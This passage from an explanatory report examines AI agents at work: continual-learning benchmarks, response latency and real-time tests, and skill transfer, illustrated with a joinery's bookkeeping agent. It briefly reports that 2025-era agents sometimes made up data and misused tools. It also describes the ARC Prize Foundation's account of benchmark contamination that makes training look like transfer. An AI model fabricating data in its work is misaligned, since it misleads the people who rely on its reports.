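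Nearly half of the average comes from sales forecasting, and without that task the average would be 16%. Each item in the sales task gives the agent one shop's records for the past year, and earlier records are gone unless the agent has kept them. An agent with a history can therefore base its forecast on several years of data, while a reset agent has only one. Some of the advantage comes from having this extra information rather than from becoming a better forecaster, and the gain doesn't separate the two.

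The researchers also tested several dedicated memory systems. With *notepad*, the model keeps notes and revises them at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each item. In the next table, reward is each system's score relative to that of GPT-5.4 without memory, on a scale where 100% is the maximum.

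| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
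| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. This holds for reward, but the evidence on gain is less clear. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain history had almost the same gain, and the margins of error were several points either way. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures that put Mem0 ahead, at 22.4% to 18.9%. In these results, the more elaborate systems had no reliable advantage over plain history, and ACE cost more than three times as much as plain history with the same model while gaining less than half as much.

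Remembering the wrong things can also make a system perform worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) when the researchers reset it before each hand, but only 115 when it had its notepad. The notes evidently contained conclusions about its opponents that reduced its winnings, perhaps because the opponents changed during the sequence.

### Holding on to mistakes and overreacting to feedback

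Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early and keep it, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa suggests in the talk that written notes may make this worse, because a model may rely on what it has already written and be slow to change it. This is an intuition that the researchers have not tested.

Agents also sometimes overcorrected. In one sales run, an agent concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After its next score was slightly lower, it concluded that it had underestimated demand and predicted that sales would rise from 321 to 580 over five years. A human forecaster who had guessed too high and then too low would probably try a number in between.

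In the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients using a series of studies that each recorded only some of the relevant facts. By the fifteenth study, it had seen information about family history and test results that applied to most of the groups. It treated 28 of the groups as belonging to another study and gave them all the same estimate. This information was in its history, and a recall test might well have shown that the agent could retrieve it, but the agent did not identify it as relevant.

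The researchers split each system's gain into two parts to find out whether learning survives a change of circumstances. *Stability* is the gain on the first item after the change, when the system has only its earlier experience to go on. *Plasticity* is the gain on later items, once the system has had some feedback on the new situation. GPT-5.4 with plain history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from adapting afresh after each change. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well. An employer needs both. If the joinery changed its accounting program, the agent would need to remember the customers and learn the new menus.

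These sequences are much shorter than a job. The longest has 120 hands of poker, and Asawa points out that people keep learning over hundreds or thousands of tasks. Short sequences also favour simply keeping the history in the context window, which would not be possible for a year of office work. None of the systems updated its weights. There is also no human score yet for comparison, so a gain of 25.4% does not mean that an agent learns a quarter as much as a person would.

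### Newer models

The models in these tests date from early 2026, and better ones have since appeared. In late November the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, none of which uses Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested Fable models on a card game in which a model plays eight practice games and then two that count. Its headline figure is the better of the two scored games, which reflects both what the model learned and how well it could already play. Epoch AI also compares these results with runs in which the model has no chance to learn, but it has kept that analysis internal since September 2026, so neither source reports how much Fable improves with experience.

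A more capable model doesn't necessarily gain more from experience. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and a model that already does well without experience has less left to learn. The 25.4% figure applies to a particular set of systems from the first half of 2026 and shouldn't be read as a limit on what AI can do.

### Connected assignments in professional work

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles in fields such as finance, law and engineering. Each task has five assignments, or levels, in the same working context. In one task, an agent helps a team whose chip is based on an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes in newer versions, investigates a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review,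 and writes a notice for customers who own affected chips. Several of these assignments draw on the original list of fixes.

An agent must pass each level to unlock the next. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. The team tested 17 combinations of model and harness, and each kept its notes and skills from one task to the next.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. The team then reran the whole exam, telling any agent that failed a level which broad category of the checklist it had failed and letting it revise and resubmit once. In this second run, Opus 5 cleared 47.7% of levels and finished all five levels in 28 tasks (23.3%).

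Across the 17 systems, the median improvement from this feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, and one system did slightly worse. The improvement is useful to employers, who can often return work with comments. But it mainly shows that agents can correct an assignment when told roughly what is wrong. They would need to make fewer mistakes on later assignments to show that they had learned from the comments.

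### Why the totals cannot show learning

It might seem that clearing nearly half the levels but finishing less than a quarter of the tasks means that agents get worse as the work goes on. The locked levels would produce this pattern anyway. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has the same probability p of passing every level it reaches. Then

share of tasks finished = p⁵

share of levels cleared = (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

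If p is 75%, the agent would finish 23.7% of tasks and clear 45.8% of levels, close to the actual 23.3% and 47.7%. An agent that neither improves nor declines could therefore have produced almost the same results.

The results for each level give more detail.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks cleared to this level, if p is always 75% | 75.0% | 56.3% | 42.2% | 31.6% | 23.7% |
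| Tasks cleared to this level, Opus 5 | 85.8% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| Opus 5's pass rate on the levels it reached | 85.8% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 85.1% | 70.0% |

Opus 5's pass rate goes up and down without a clear trend, and the last figure is based on only 40 tasks. Across all 17 systems, the median pass rate rises from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. However, the CLE Team warns that the agents reach later levels only on tasks where they have already done well, so the rise may not reflect learning.

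An agent's pass rate can rise sharply from level to level even if the agent never learns anything. Suppose it passes 95% of levels in half of the tasks and 40% in the other half. Its pass rate at level 1 is 68%. Most of the tasks in the second half then drop out because the agent fails a level, so its pass rate rises to 79% at level 2 and 93% at level 5.

The exam's checklists grow from about 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5, which could also hide learning that did take place. If an agent were equally likely to satisfy each item, and one mistake did not make another more likely, an agent with a 75% chance of passing a level with 19 items would have a 57% chance of passing one with 37. An agent whose pass rate stayed the same might therefore be improving just fast enough to keep up with harder work.

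Comparing agents that keep their experience with agents that start afresh would settle whether they get better with experience. The CLE Team describes such a comparison, in which the harness would be reset before each task, but reports no results. The exam is good evidence of how often agents can complete a connected series of professional assignments, which matters to anyone considering using one, but it does not measure how much their experience contributed.

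Its results also depend heavily on the harness. Given a second chance at each level, the same six models cleared an average of 28% of levels with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 17% with another called OpenClaw. Better use of past experience may explain part of the difference, but so might better handling of tools and files within a single assignment.

### Working faster without doing better work

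AgentCL, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues released in June 2026, controls more closely how each task relates to the ones before it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arranging coding, research and language-reasoning tasks into planned sequences that test memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks. At the joinery, an agent might learn to record a deposit on one job and to divide timber costs on another, then get a job that requires both. This control makes it easier to tell why an agent improved. Real work is less orderly, and the lesson an employee needs may be months old and mixed in with hundreds that do not apply.

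In November 2026, Qin and colleagues published a comparison that used machine-learning research as the job. Their agents had to build models that forecast electricity use or road traffic, predict outcomes from tables of data, or find the formula behind a set of measurements. They worked through sequences of three to five related tasks and normally had 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and another started each task afresh.

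The researchers looked at the quality of the final result and also at how early the agent found good solutions. For the latter, they averaged the quality of the best solution so far over the whole time allowed:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score by time t) dt

B is the time allowed. An agent that reaches a score of 80 five minutes into a 30-minute task, and never improves on it, has a U of 67. If it reaches the same score after 15 minutes, its U is 40.

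| Agent's model | Gain in U, out of 100 | Gain in final score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better ones. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents with experience led those that started afresh by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, the agents without experience had narrowed the gap to 1.2 points. Most of the advantage came from a quicker or better start. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first working solution about nine minutes sooner with experience. When the researchers adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent did better with experience from that point on.

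A quick start has economic value of its own. If the joinery's agent no longer has to find its way around the files each month, the owner gets the accounts sooner and pays for less computing, but might still find as many mistakes in them as before.

The researchers also tested whether the content of the experience mattered. On one sequence of forecasting tasks, agents started each task afresh but received cards of lessons they had written earlier. Some agents got cards from the same sequence, some from an unrelated one, and some got none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. The cards may have helped by giving general advice about how to run experiments, but a test on one sequence cannot establish this.

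Some agents relied too much on old lessons. In one run, very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using one type of model when others would have worked better. The researchers suggest recording where each lesson came from and when it applies, so that an agent can check it before using it.

Most of these results come from a single pair of runs, and a sequence of five tasks lasts about two and a half hours. In some of the artificial sequences, experience helped more on later tasks, which suggests that its benefits can build up. Over a longer period, errors could equally build up, because one bad assumption in a shared file can affect everything that follows.

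### What agents have to learn from

Gains are larger when the earlier work closely resembles the later work. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests agents that act through a physical or simulated body. In one set-up, Claude Code with the model Qwen3.8-Flash completed 3% of advanced tasks when it attempted them directly. After practising on two related basic tasks, it completed 27% if it kept the practice in its context window and 31% if it turned the practice into reusable skills. The researchers chose the practice to suit each advanced task, so an agent that takes whatever work comes in would get less helpful practice.

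Much ordinary work is repetitive, so getting better at the same task is useful. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the same 97 tasks four times. With access to stored feedback, it solved 26 in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Without the feedback, its results stayed flat. Feedback also enabled it to solve 28 of the 57 tasks it never solved without feedback. A joinery's month-end accounts are similar work, since most of the steps are the same every month. The experiment is less informative about jobs the agent has not done before.

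The form of the feedback matters too. In *AhaBench* (2026), a full worked procedure helped models more than the answer to a related problem. GPT-5.4 solved 56.5% of the problems with no help, 73.9% of the same problems with the answer, and 95.7% with the procedure. The gap between the two kinds of help was wider for a weaker model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which solved 15% with no help, 25% with the answer and 85% with the procedure.

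At work, an agent often gets the correct answer without the reason for it. A busy business owner may move an entry from one account to another without saying why. Explaining the correction gives the agent a better chance of handling the next case, but it adds to the briefing time.

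## How fast do AI systems work, and which jobs are too quick for them?

AI systems are very fast at some work and slow at other work. An agent can write a report in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it may need ten seconds to decide where to click. Experience does not remove this delay. The agents Qin and colleagues tested found good solutions sooner when they kept their history, but the models behind them ran no faster.

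### What sets the response time

For one step of work, the response time is roughly

wait to start + (input tokens ÷ reading speed) + (output tokens × time per token) + tool time

The wait before a model starts responding includes the trip over the network and any queue at the provider. The model can read the tokens of a request in parallel because they are all available at the start, but it has to write one token at a time because each depends on the ones before it. When the output is long, writing takes nearly all of the model's time, so *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures time by the number of tokens written.

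The output includes any reasoning that the model writes before its answer, though the user often does not see this reasoning. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models interview simulated patients and limited how long the models could reason before each reply. Both models diagnosed most accurately with about 400 tokens of reasoning, which took about four seconds. The reply itself would have taken a fraction of a second.

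Tool time is the time the agent spends waiting for anything outside the model, such as a web page loading or a program running its tests. An agent repeats the whole sequence at every step. Suppose the joinery's agent must open four screens to find a supplier's payment. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning per screen at 100 tokens per second, and each screen takes a second to load, the supplier waits 16 seconds.

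At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 4,500 words per minute. Wang and colleagues use a figure of 30 to 60 words per minute for human typing. The agent in this example writes at least 75 times as fast as a typist, but it is still slow because most of what it writes is reasoning that the supplier never hears.

### The trade between speed and cost

Providers share each read of a model's weights among many users, which makes each token cheaper but slower to arrive. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) measured this effect on Nvidia's B300 data-centre chip, using a small model with 1.7 billion weights and a context of about 16,000 tokens per user. The last column of this table shows the chip's output with 16 users divided by its output with fewer.

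| Users sharing the chip | Time to write 1,000 tokens | Chip's total output per second | Chip time per token, relative to 16 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 s | 445 tokens | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2.95 s | 1,284 tokens | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6.35 s | 2,346 tokens | 1 |

A user who has the chip to themselves gets an answer in about a third of the time it takes when 16 users share it, but each token takes more than five times as much chip time and nearly three times as much electricity. Going from 16 users to four is a better compromise, because it more than halves the wait while less than doubling the chip time per token. The figures will differ for larger models, but providers face the same tradeoff between speed and efficiency.

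Some providers already charge more for speed. *脈絡拆解* (Chiang, 2026), a Chinese-language commentary on Nvidia's GTC 2026 keynote, describes a chart in which Jensen Huang divided the market into four levels: free, $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens. Huang added that a $150 level might follow. The more expensive levels also include larger models and longer context windows, so speed accounts for only part of the price difference. For a 1,000-token reply to the supplier, the joinery would pay 4.5 cents at the $45 level and 0.3 cents at the $3 level, and it might gladly pay the difference. An agent that uses 10 million tokens on a long task would cost $450 instead of $30, and few owners would pay that much more to get the month-end accounts an hour earlier.

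A narrower model can be faster and cheaper. Jev, a commercial *decision model*, chooses from a list of options that the application gives it instead of composing text. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), Jev took 0.52 seconds on average to choose an action in a video game and cost about one cent per game. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per action and cost 51 cents per game. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model sold for its speed, took 1.6 seconds and cost 32 cents.

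Better hardware could reduce this trade-off. In Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes most of the delay in fast systems to communication between chips, and expects relatively big models to run at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose start-up is designing a chip for small models, expect the chip to generate 19,921 tokens per second for each of 12 users. That would be 110 times as fast as the B300 with the same number of users, and would cut an agent's average reasoning step from 2.46 seconds to 57 milliseconds.

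The chip achieves this by having one model design built into its circuits and all the weights stored next to them, so nothing has to come from external memory. Nobody has manufactured it yet, and the company's figures come from simulations of the circuits. The company also estimates that better-tuned software on the B300 would roughly halve the chip's advantage. Such a chip could speed up a large model by running a small model that drafts the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. In the company's simulations, this gave a speedup of up to 6.6 times for a single user.

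### Where AI is already faster than people

Agents are usually far quicker than people at work that consists mainly of reading, writing and programming. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the two on 16 realistic tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Agents delivered the work 88.3% to 96.6% faster than an average human worker, which makes them between 8.5 and 29 times as fast if the percentages refer to time saved. But their work was of lower quality, and they sometimes made up data or misused tools. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding on quality is less likely to hold today than the one on speed.

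Agents can also outpace experts under time pressure. The Video Browser Showdown is a contest in which people race to find scenes in a large collection of videos. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) gave agents tasks of this kind and compared their results with past expert performances. In searches for one described scene, each of three agent runs solved nine of 11 tasks. On eight of the nine tasks that both agents and experts solved, at least one agent run beat the fastest expert. Using the best of three runs favours the agents a little, but the experts' figure is also the best of several.

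The time an agent takes varies widely, even between models of similar ability. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents had to find and fix bugs by using a piece of software. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 averaged about 13 minutes per task, while Kimi K3 took 90 minutes and Qwen 3.8 Flash took 102, with similar or lower pass rates. On three tasks, Qwen worked for nearly eight hours without producing a fix. An employer with a deadline therefore needs to consider how long a model typically works on a task, as well as how fast it generates text.

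Operating a screen is a clear exception. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on single controls like those on web pages. The quickest set-up, with GPT-5.4 mini, took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest, with GPT-5 mini working from raw pixels, took 21.5 times as long and averaged 71.8 seconds per successful task, which implies that a person needs about three seconds. These are small models, but the pattern fits the speed scores in the ten-ability framework, where GPT-5 passed in reading and writing but failed at moving a mouse pointer. An agent with a direct software connection to the joinery's ledger will be much quicker than one that has to click through its menus.

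### The timing study of Perplexity's agent

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Computer, an agent sold by the AI company Perplexity, cut the time for a set of matched tasks from 269 minutes to 36. Perplexity, which announced the study as a collaboration with Harvard, has a commercial interest in the result.

The researchers drew 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user had sent almost the same opening request to both Computer and Search, Perplexity's question-answering product. The pairs came from the three months after Computer's launch in February 2026. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. The researchers assumed that a Search user has to do the remaining work by hand.

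Yang's own essay, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, explains that the researchers estimated the time for that manual work rather than measuring it. They sorted Computer's tool calls into those that look for information, which Search already does, and those that take an action. They then assigned each action the time an experienced person would need. A language model's estimates gave similar results, and 25 interviews with users suggested even larger savings, from 5 to 300 times.

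The 36-minute total for Computer consists of 26 minutes of machine work and an assumed 10 minutes for a person to give instructions and check the result. The agent would still save time if the manual times were seven times too high, or if oversight took up to 24 times as long as assumed, so the conclusion that it saves time is much firmer than the 87% figure.

The tool-based method may also overstate the saving by an amount that is hard to check, because an agent sometimes takes steps that a person would skip, and the method includes those steps when it estimates the person's time. The users were early adopters who chose their own tasks and already had Search, so the figures do not measure what an office with no AI would save. Yang advises treating them as order-of-magnitude estimates.

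### How much a faster model would help

Speeding up one part of a job helps less as the other parts take up more of the time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the exact relation:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The first term in the denominator is the share of time that does not change. As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f).

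Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, reportedly estimated that even an infinitely fast model would make agents' work only two to three times faster, because agents also have to wait for their tools. Human programmers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but the same wait seriously delays an agent that works far faster than they do. Dean discussed the problem with Dally at GTC 2026. Computer Weekly reports this reasoning but not the figure.

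Setting the limit on the speed-up, 1/(1 − f), to two gives an f of one half, and setting it to three gives two thirds. Dean's estimate therefore implies that the model takes half to two thirds of the time and that tools and other waiting take the rest.

| Share of time spent in the model | Model twice as fast | Model 10 times as fast | Model infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
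| Two thirds | 1.5× | 2.5× | 3× |
| Nine tenths | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

On these figures, a tenfold faster model would deliver most of the possible benefit, and after that, speeding up the tools would help more. Dean also recommended faster tools, saying that business applications should let agents work on spreadsheets and documents directly through code. The law also applies to Perplexity's figures. The 26 minutes of machine work make up 72% of the 36-minute total, so even an instantaneous agent would make the whole task at most 3.6 times faster, unless people also spent less time on instructions and checks.

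Amdahl's law assumes that a late result is worth as much as an early one, apart from the time lost waiting. This is roughly true of month-end accounts but not of answering phone calls, where halving an agent's delay may turn it from useless to useful.

### Tests in which the world keeps moving

In most benchmarks, the software doesn't change until the agent acts, so being slow doesn't lower an agent's score. Several groups have now built tests that keep running while the agent decides what to do, and they find that delay alone can make a capable model perform poorly.

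*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small video games that an agent plays using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In one, it has to enter a code by clicking keys that drift and rotate, so a key may have moved by the time the click arrives. The researchers could run each game at normal speed, slow it down, or freeze it while the model decided. They kept everything else the same, including the model's speed.

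GPT-6 Astra played all 100 games at the highest difficulty with two settings for how much it reasons. The table gives the share of games it won, and a dash marks a combination the paper does not report.

| Speed of the game | High reasoning | Low reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 8% |
| 4 times slower | 17% | – |
| 16 times slower | 48% | – |
| 64 times slower | 57% | 42% |
| Frozen while the model decides | 75% | 58% |

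These figures all cover the same real-time games. Aggarwal and Welleck also report a score of 66%, but on a separate set of 100 games that they altered to remove the need for quick reactions.

The result makes sense because agents often need more than ten seconds to choose one action. When the game runs 16 times slower, it advances only about 0.6 seconds during ten seconds of thought, which is closer to a human player's delay. More reasoning helped mainly when agents had time for it, adding 17 percentage points with the game frozen but only one at normal speed.

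Delay does not explain every failure, since Astra still lost a quarter of the frozen games. Other problems matter more for weaker models. GPT-6 Luna won 6% of games at normal speed, averaged over five levels of difficulty, and only 29.8% when they were frozen. It improved when researchers gave it written rules for unfamiliar controls, so part of its trouble was working out how each game behaved.

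People also find the games hard. One of the two researchers tried 20 unfamiliar games and won nine (45%), in 2.2 minutes each on average. Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt and cost $4.50. The comparison is rough, since it rests on one player and 20 games, but a person with ordinary reactions clearly did much better than Astra's 9% at the same speed.

The agents in these games also have to interpret images, which adds time and mistakes. Pan and colleagues removed that difficulty by describing the state of each game in text. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, uses six types of game, including *Tetris*, *Snake* and *Mario*. Until the model responds, the game continues with the model's last command. In one round of *Snake*, the model correctly chose to turn left, but its answer took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so turning left had become fatal by the time the snake turned.

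When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types. When they kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev 13.51. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a two-player war game, where models that reason at length won when the players took turns and quicker models won in real time. But speed alone did not produce high scores. Most of the decision models in RealtimeBench answered in well under a second, yet no model averaged more than 16.62 without further help.

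### Decisions that go out of date

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) is closer to office and factory work than *Snake* is. Its eight scripted scenarios cover customer calls, an assembly station, software debugging and a spoken presentation. In one call, the system has to pause the recording while a customer reads out card details, and even a correct decision leaves the card number on the recording if it comes too late.

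An application of this kind keeps applying the last decision it received until a new one arrives. Lin and Wang therefore measure the share of time in which the decision in force is the right one. Suppose a system is never wrong but always takes L seconds to respond. If the right decision takes K different values in turn over a period of T seconds, and each lasts longer than L, then

share of time correct = 1 − K × L / T

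Each scenario has 60 steps of eight seconds, or 480 seconds in total, and calls for about 23 decisions in turn. GPT-6 Astra typically takes 2.35 seconds to respond, so it should lose about 23 × 2.35 = 54 seconds and be correct 89% of the time. Its measured accuracy was 87.5%. If events came four times as fast, and each decision still stayed right for longer than the model took to respond, the model would be out of date 45% of the time.

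The next table averages over steps of half a second to eight seconds, with equal weight for each doubling.

| System | Typical response time | Correct if delay is ignored | Correct decision in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 1.36 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |

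The ranking of the systems reverses when speed is taken into account. Astra almost never made a wrong decision, but nearly half of its decisions were out of date, while Jev was rarely late but often wrong. A firm's choice between them should depend on how fast its work changes, because Astra had the best score of all the systems at eight seconds per step.

The scenarios are synthetic, and the researchers wrote out the rules for every decision, which real employers rarely do. The scoring also gives every second of error the same weight. An outdated instruction at the assembly station may do no harm if it lasts only a few seconds, but recording card details for that long may break the payment industry's rules.

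### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

A slow model can still contribute to a quick task if a faster system carries out the actions. Researchers have tried several ways to divide the work between the two.

Lin and Wang let a fast model answer first and a slow one correct it. Their best pair, Perplexity Decider with corrections from Astra, had the right decision in force 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for Perplexity Decider alone and 49.5% for Astra alone. Letting late corrections overwrite newer decisions can make a pair worse than its fast model alone. With one step per second, Jev was correct 56.7% of the time by itself, but only 49.4% with such corrections from Terra. Pairs with a weak fast model did worse than the slow model alone. Lin and Wang computed these results by combining separate recordings, so the results do not show how a pair would perform when both models run together.

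In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed AgileThinker, a design in which a planning model reasons without interruption while a quick model chooses each move and can read the planner's unfinished reasoning. They tested it with DeepSeek models in three games. As the time available shrank, the score of a planner working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The planner did badly because it kept carrying out plans for situations that had passed. As the games grew more complex, the score of a quick model working alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

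The reasoning model scored only 0.01 when it was simply cut off as time ran out, against 0.39 for a model designed to give short answers. The models are old, and the pace was slow: even the shortest step left time for 4,000 tokens, or 40 seconds at 100 tokens per second. The tests are better evidence for the division of labour than for its use in anything as quick as conversation.

Pan and colleagues used the slower model, GPT-6.1-sol, only between attempts. It studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow next time. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised the score on a separate set of games. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. The instructions also raised the average scores of three other models.

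Practice was essential. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the record of failures alone, Jev's score did not improve. Practising first is like having an expert test a manual on the shop floor before the employer gives it to staff. It requires a safe place to practise, such as a game, and a live switchboard doesn't offer one.

A slow model can also write a program to handle the part that needs speed. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, its score on the real-time games rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, so the model itself only had to decide what the script should do. Its score was still far below the 75% it achieved with the games frozen. This method works only where a program can reliably extract what matters from the screen and the model can prepare for what will happen.

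### Jobs with short time limits

People in conversation usually reply after about 0.2 seconds and rarely pause for more than four seconds, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues. This timing matters in jobs that depend on keeping a conversation going, such as reception work, interpreting and telephone sales. A model that answers immediately can reply in time, but with some loss of quality. In simulated medical interviews, Qwen3.6-27B diagnosed 35.5% of patients correctly when it replied immediately and 46.7% when it reasoned first, with a delay of 2.56 seconds.

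Wang and colleagues cut the delay to 1.43 seconds, with no loss of accuracy, by having the model reason while the patient is composing a reply. The model guesses what the reply might be and reasons about each possibility, so if one of the guesses is close, it has already done most of the reasoning. This helped more in a guessing game with yes-or-no answers and less in open-ended requests, where replies are harder to predict. These times assume that the model writes 100 tokens per second, so faster hardware would shorten them.

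Callers also accept some waits. If a human clerk asks for twenty seconds to find a payment, the supplier will usually hold. The joinery's agent could also ask for time, provided a quick model keeps the conversation going while a slower one searches the ledger. It is harder to handle an exchange where every reply needs careful thought, such as a negotiation over a disputed bill.

Operating machinery often requires faster responses than conversation does. A crane or forklift driver has to react in time to avoid hitting someone who steps into the way. Advice can also come too late to be useful. In a 2021 experiment that Lin and Wang cite, people following step-by-step instructions for a manual task worked 12% slower when each instruction lagged by 1.65 seconds and 26% slower when it lagged by 3 seconds. Astra's delay of 2.35 seconds falls between the two.

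Fast systems without a language model already do much of this work. Industrial controllers stop a press when a guard opens, and robots keep moving while they compute the next action, or predict where things will be when it starts. Trading firms use conventional programs to place and cancel orders in far less than a second. A language model would be far too slow to replace these programs, but it can help write them, and it can read a company's accounts faster than any analyst.

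Software can almost instantly calculate which ambulance is nearest, but a dispatcher also has to question a frightened caller, notice that the address makes no sense, and change the plan when a road closes. These tasks require judgement within seconds, in situations that nobody could have scripted. Someone with a similar job title who plans the next day's deliveries has hours to think, so a slow agent could do that work. Time limits therefore often rule out agents for some tasks in an occupation but not for the rest.

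## How well does skill at one task carry over to another?

Nobody can train an AI system on every task an employer will ever give it, so its usefulness depends partly on how well its skills carry over to new work. The new work can differ from the training by more or less:

- **New examples of a familiar task.** The joinery's agent has entered thousands of invoices and now receives one from a supplier it hasn't dealt with before.
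- **New tasks in a familiar field.** An agent trained on invoices and bank statements has to value half-finished kitchens for the year-end accounts.
- **New fields.** The owner asks the bookkeeping agent to plan the order in which the workshop cuts and assembles its jobs.

Whether a task is new or routine for an AI system depends on the system's training. For example, estimating the value of half-finished work is routine for an agent that has practised on thousands of such valuations, but new to one that hasn't.

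Researchers call the carry-over *transfer*. From task A to task B, it is

transfer = score on B after training on A − score on B without that training

Suppose an agent completes 40% of payroll tasks. Training it on invoices raises that to 50%, while training it on payroll itself would have raised it to 80%. The transfer is 10 percentage points, a quarter of the 40-point gain from direct training.

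A high score on payroll tasks doesn't by itself show that an AI agent's skill carried over from other tasks, because the agent may have trained on payroll. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't work out how much of a leading model's score comes from such training.

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't ensure that a high score reflects transfer either. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how broad training can look like transfer. A developer has a model invent tasks like the public examples, solve them and check the solutions, then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, little in the secret ones is new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. When it tested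 Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave only numbers, but the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for them.

An employer may not care whether an agent worked out how to do the payroll or had practised it in training, as long as the payroll is right. The difference matters when the work moves outside what the training covered, for example because the tax office changes a form. An agent with broad training but little transfer can do well up to a limit its employer cannot see, so a good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how it will handle unusual ones.

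### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Benchmarks in different categories correlated almost as strongly (median 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

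Factor analysis and principal component analysis are ways to find a few underlying quantities that could account for such a pattern. In the simplest case, k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, and the largest component accounts for

share of variation = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k
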